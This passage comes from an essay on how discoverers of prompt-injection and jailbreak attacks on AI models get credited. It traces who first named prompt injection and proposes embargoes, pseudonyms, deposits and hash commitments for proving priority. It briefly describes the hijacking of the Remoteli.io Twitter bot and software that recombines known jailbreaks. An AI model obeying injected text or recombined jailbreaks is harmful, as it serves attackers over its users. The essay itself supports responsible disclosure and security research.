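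Goodside was not the first to raise the idea in public either. In May, @himbodhisattva had asked whether somebody could do to services built on GPT-3 what SQL injection does to databases, and had used the name that Willison later made popular. Willison (2025) credits that user with coining the term four months before he did, and says he did not discover the attack himself. However, *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025) quotes an Economist article saying that he and others coined the term independently. Such accounts can differ without anyone lying, because different people may be the first to see an idea, publish it, demonstrate it and name it successfully.

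Even within Preamble, accounts of who discovered the attack differ. Cefalu wrote that he did, whereas the chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, credits "our team" in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026). The paper lists Hezekiah Branch first, Cefalu second and McHugh third, but outsiders can't tell from that order who had the idea.

McHugh says the company withheld its methods because the attack was so simple and effective. But he also writes that it posed no critical threat in 2022, because the models of the time had no access to company databases or other people's computers, so the secrecy probably protected few people. It didn't lead to a lasting fix either, since the attack still worked in September. Preamble could have announced in May, without giving examples, that it had reported a serious weakness. That would have given it a much better claim to priority.

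Waiting is risky for any finder. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else publishes the same attack. After $n$ months, the chance that the first finder has lost public priority is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This is 27% after three months and 72% after a year. A simple attack is easier for others to find, so its finder has more reason to worry about a long embargo.

### When a shared report has no name on it

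The conflict is sharper when companies share techniques with each other, because an anonymised description can't name the person who devised the technique. The name would reveal which company shared it if that person works there, and might do so if they are an outsider who took part in that company's bounty.

Naming the people who devised a technique can reveal the technique itself. If Maple and colleagues individually thanked the originators of the attacks in MLCommons' benchmark, a reader could look up those people's publications and work out much of the secret selection. So the people whose work made the benchmark possible get no specific credit for it. MLCommons could instead thank a much larger group of researchers, including some whose attacks it didn't use.

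Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE's form for reporting AI incidents doesn't allow anonymous reporters and has no route to public disclosure. MITRE could therefore keep reporters' names and credit them later. But the person who reports a technique may not have devised it, so a scheme meant to give credit should ask who did each and store the answers separately from the record it shares.

### Ways to postpone credit without losing it

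The simplest remedy is to give credit when the embargo ends. The tester who found the weather-forecast trick, for example, would report it, the developers would repair their models, and on an agreed date they would publish a general description with the tester's name. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearinghouse to do this. If the technique leaks or somebody else publishes it first, the agreement should require the clearinghouse to announce the tester's name and report date that day. Under a secrecy agreement with no end date, the tester would never be credited in this way.

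A stable pseudonym lets a finder build up a record before giving a real name. The clearinghouse could credit every report from the same person to "Finder 17", as long as the combined reports don't reveal who that is. Pseudonyms already work in this field, since Willison credited @himbodhisattva under one. They don't help much with a job application unless the finder can later prove ownership. To allow this, the finder can publish one half of a cryptographic key pair with the first report and keep the other half secret. Only someone with the secret half can sign a later message that can be checked with the published half.

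In a timestamped deposit, a third party receives the full write-up, records the date and keeps the text confidential. It can later confirm when it received the write-up and compare the text with a rival's claim. It can also have an expert test the attack at the time of deposit, which no later test can fully replace if the developer has since changed the model. The finder has to trust the third party not to leak the text.

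Preamble's email to OpenAI was something like a deposit, but OpenAI was hardly a neutral witness. Preamble also filed a patent application on defences against the attack, which it called "command injection". A patent office is a good witness because it records the filing date and normally publishes an application after about 18 months. But a patent also lets its owner forbid others to use the defence, which makes it a poor reward for a warning meant to protect everyone.

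### What a hash proves

A finder who doesn't want to trust anyone with the write-up can publish a hash of it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a text, and it works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can recover a long, unpredictable text from its hash. The finder would proceed as follows.

1. Write up the attack, including the finder's name, the model and the date of the test.
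2. Add a long random string to the write-up and calculate the hash of the two together.
3. Publish the hash somewhere public that records the date, and keep the text and the random string secret.
4. Report the attack to the developers.
5. After the embargo, publish the text and the random string, so that anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the old hash.

If $m$ is the write-up, $r$ the random string and $H$ the hash function, the published fingerprint is

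$$c = H(r \parallel m)$$

where $\parallel$ means that one text follows the other. The random string stops people from guessing. Without it, somebody could write millions of likely one-sentence descriptions, hash them all and look for a match. A random string of 128 bits has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to go through them.

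If a text matches a hash published earlier, this proves that the text existed by the date the hash was published. If Preamble had published a hash of its write-up on 3 May, readers in September could have confirmed that the write-up existed by 3 May without relying on pictures of emails.

A matching hash doesn't prove that the person who published it had the idea. A member of a sharing circle could receive a rival's report, put its own name on it and publish a hash that afternoon, so the finder should publish the hash before sending the report to anyone. A match also can't show that nobody else had the idea earlier and kept quiet, or that the attack worked when the hash was published. Other people can test the same version of an open-weight model years later, but if a chatbot has changed since, only the developer's records may show whether the attack worked.

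A dishonest person could also publish hundreds of hashes, each for a different guess about what might fool a chatbot, and reveal only the one that proved right. A third party that records every hash from each claimant would make this obvious. A write-up that includes the model's version and several test results is much harder to produce by guessing than a single vague sentence.

To open the hash, the finder must release the exact text, which may be too dangerous if it contains a working prompt. The finder can instead hash a general description and the full prompt separately. Once the flaw is fixed, the finder publishes the description and shows the prompt only to an independent expert, who confirms that its hash matches.

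None of this makes journalists credit the right person. A hash would have helped Preamble win an argument about dates, but people would probably still have remembered Goodside's examples and the name Willison gave the attack. According to Willison, the name also confused many people who didn't know about SQL injection. They assumed that prompt injection meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, which is jailbreaking.

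### Several finders, or a company with its own claim

Bounty programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. That seems fair for money, since otherwise friends could submit the same report and collect twice. It works less well for credit, because somebody who independently found a jailbreak a week later did the same work, and giving all the recognition to the first person will encourage people to rush. Developers could name everyone who reported the attack before it became public, with the date of each report.

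Four of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said that when a company rejected their report as a duplicate, seeing the earlier report reassured them that the company was telling the truth. Five thought that companies sometimes tricked hunters to avoid paying. A developer could reduce this suspicion by publishing a daily hash of its list of known jailbreaks. When a tester reports one that is already on the list, the developer could show the entry to the tester, or to an independent expert if it is too sensitive, along with a hash published before the tester's report.

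The same record would help if a company published a technique as its own after an outsider had reported it. Under the secrecy terms of Anthropic's biological bounty, an outsider who saw the company's staff present the same idea could hardly object in public. Nor could the outsider check whether Anthropic's own testers had found the attack earlier, as they may well have. The terms don't show that Anthropic has taken credit unfairly. Companies could settle most such disputes by agreeing in advance to name outside contributors in any paper that uses their reports, and by letting outsiders publish the date of a report while its content remains secret.

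Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the recent cryptographic weaknesses independently. Because they withheld the exact dates, outsiders can't judge which company was first. Each could establish its date later if it had already deposited its findings or published a hash of them.

### Methods first seen in criminal use

Defenders sometimes learn of a technique by watching an attack. Naming the attacker as its inventor could reward a crime, since people on underground forums want a reputation. Leaving the origin out could suggest that the analyst who noticed the attack invented it. A developer can avoid both problems by writing that its staff "first observed" the technique on a certain date and crediting the analyst for detecting it. A researcher who found the same method independently could still get credit for reporting it.

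The AI Incident Database took a similar approach to an early case. On 15 September 2022, people took over an automated Twitter account run by the recruitment site Remoteli.io and made it repeat phrases of their choice. The database's entry, *Incident 352*, attributes this only to "Twitter users". They were mostly playing a prank with a method that Goodside had just made famous, so listing them as originators would have made little sense.

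### Attacks found by AI models

AI models now find so many software flaws that companies have started to credit them by name. Quartz reports that Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla have publicly credited Anthropic's Mythos model with finding flaws faster than they said their usual methods could. Such credit is useful advertising for Anthropic, but it can also help defenders. If a model that anyone can use found a flaw, defenders should expect others to find it soon.

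The CVE format has a "tool" role, separate from the finder, for tools used to find a flaw. A person who directs a model can therefore be listed as the finder and the model as the tool. VulnCheck, a security company, similarly credits Naveen Sunkavally with discovering a 2026 flaw in the messaging program ActiveMQ with help from AI. The distinction is harder to apply when somebody types one sentence and the model does the rest. A record of what the person and the model each did would be more informative than either name alone.

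The number of CVE entries a researcher has will also become a worse measure of skill. An employer who compares two candidates this way may learn mainly which of them had access to the better model. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains ActiveMQ and many other programs, takes part in Project Glasswing, and VulnCheck reports that Apache's published CVE entries have risen by more than 170%. Under CVE Program guidance for researchers working with advanced models, every qualifying public finding should also get an entry, whatever its severity.

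Crediting only the finder of a jailbreak may leave out earlier contributors. FAR.AI deserves credit for the software that recombined known jailbreaks, but the people who had posted some of the pieces online devised part of the results. If the software recorded where each piece came from, FAR.AI could credit those people too, though publishing that list for a jailbreak that still works would show attackers which pieces to combine.
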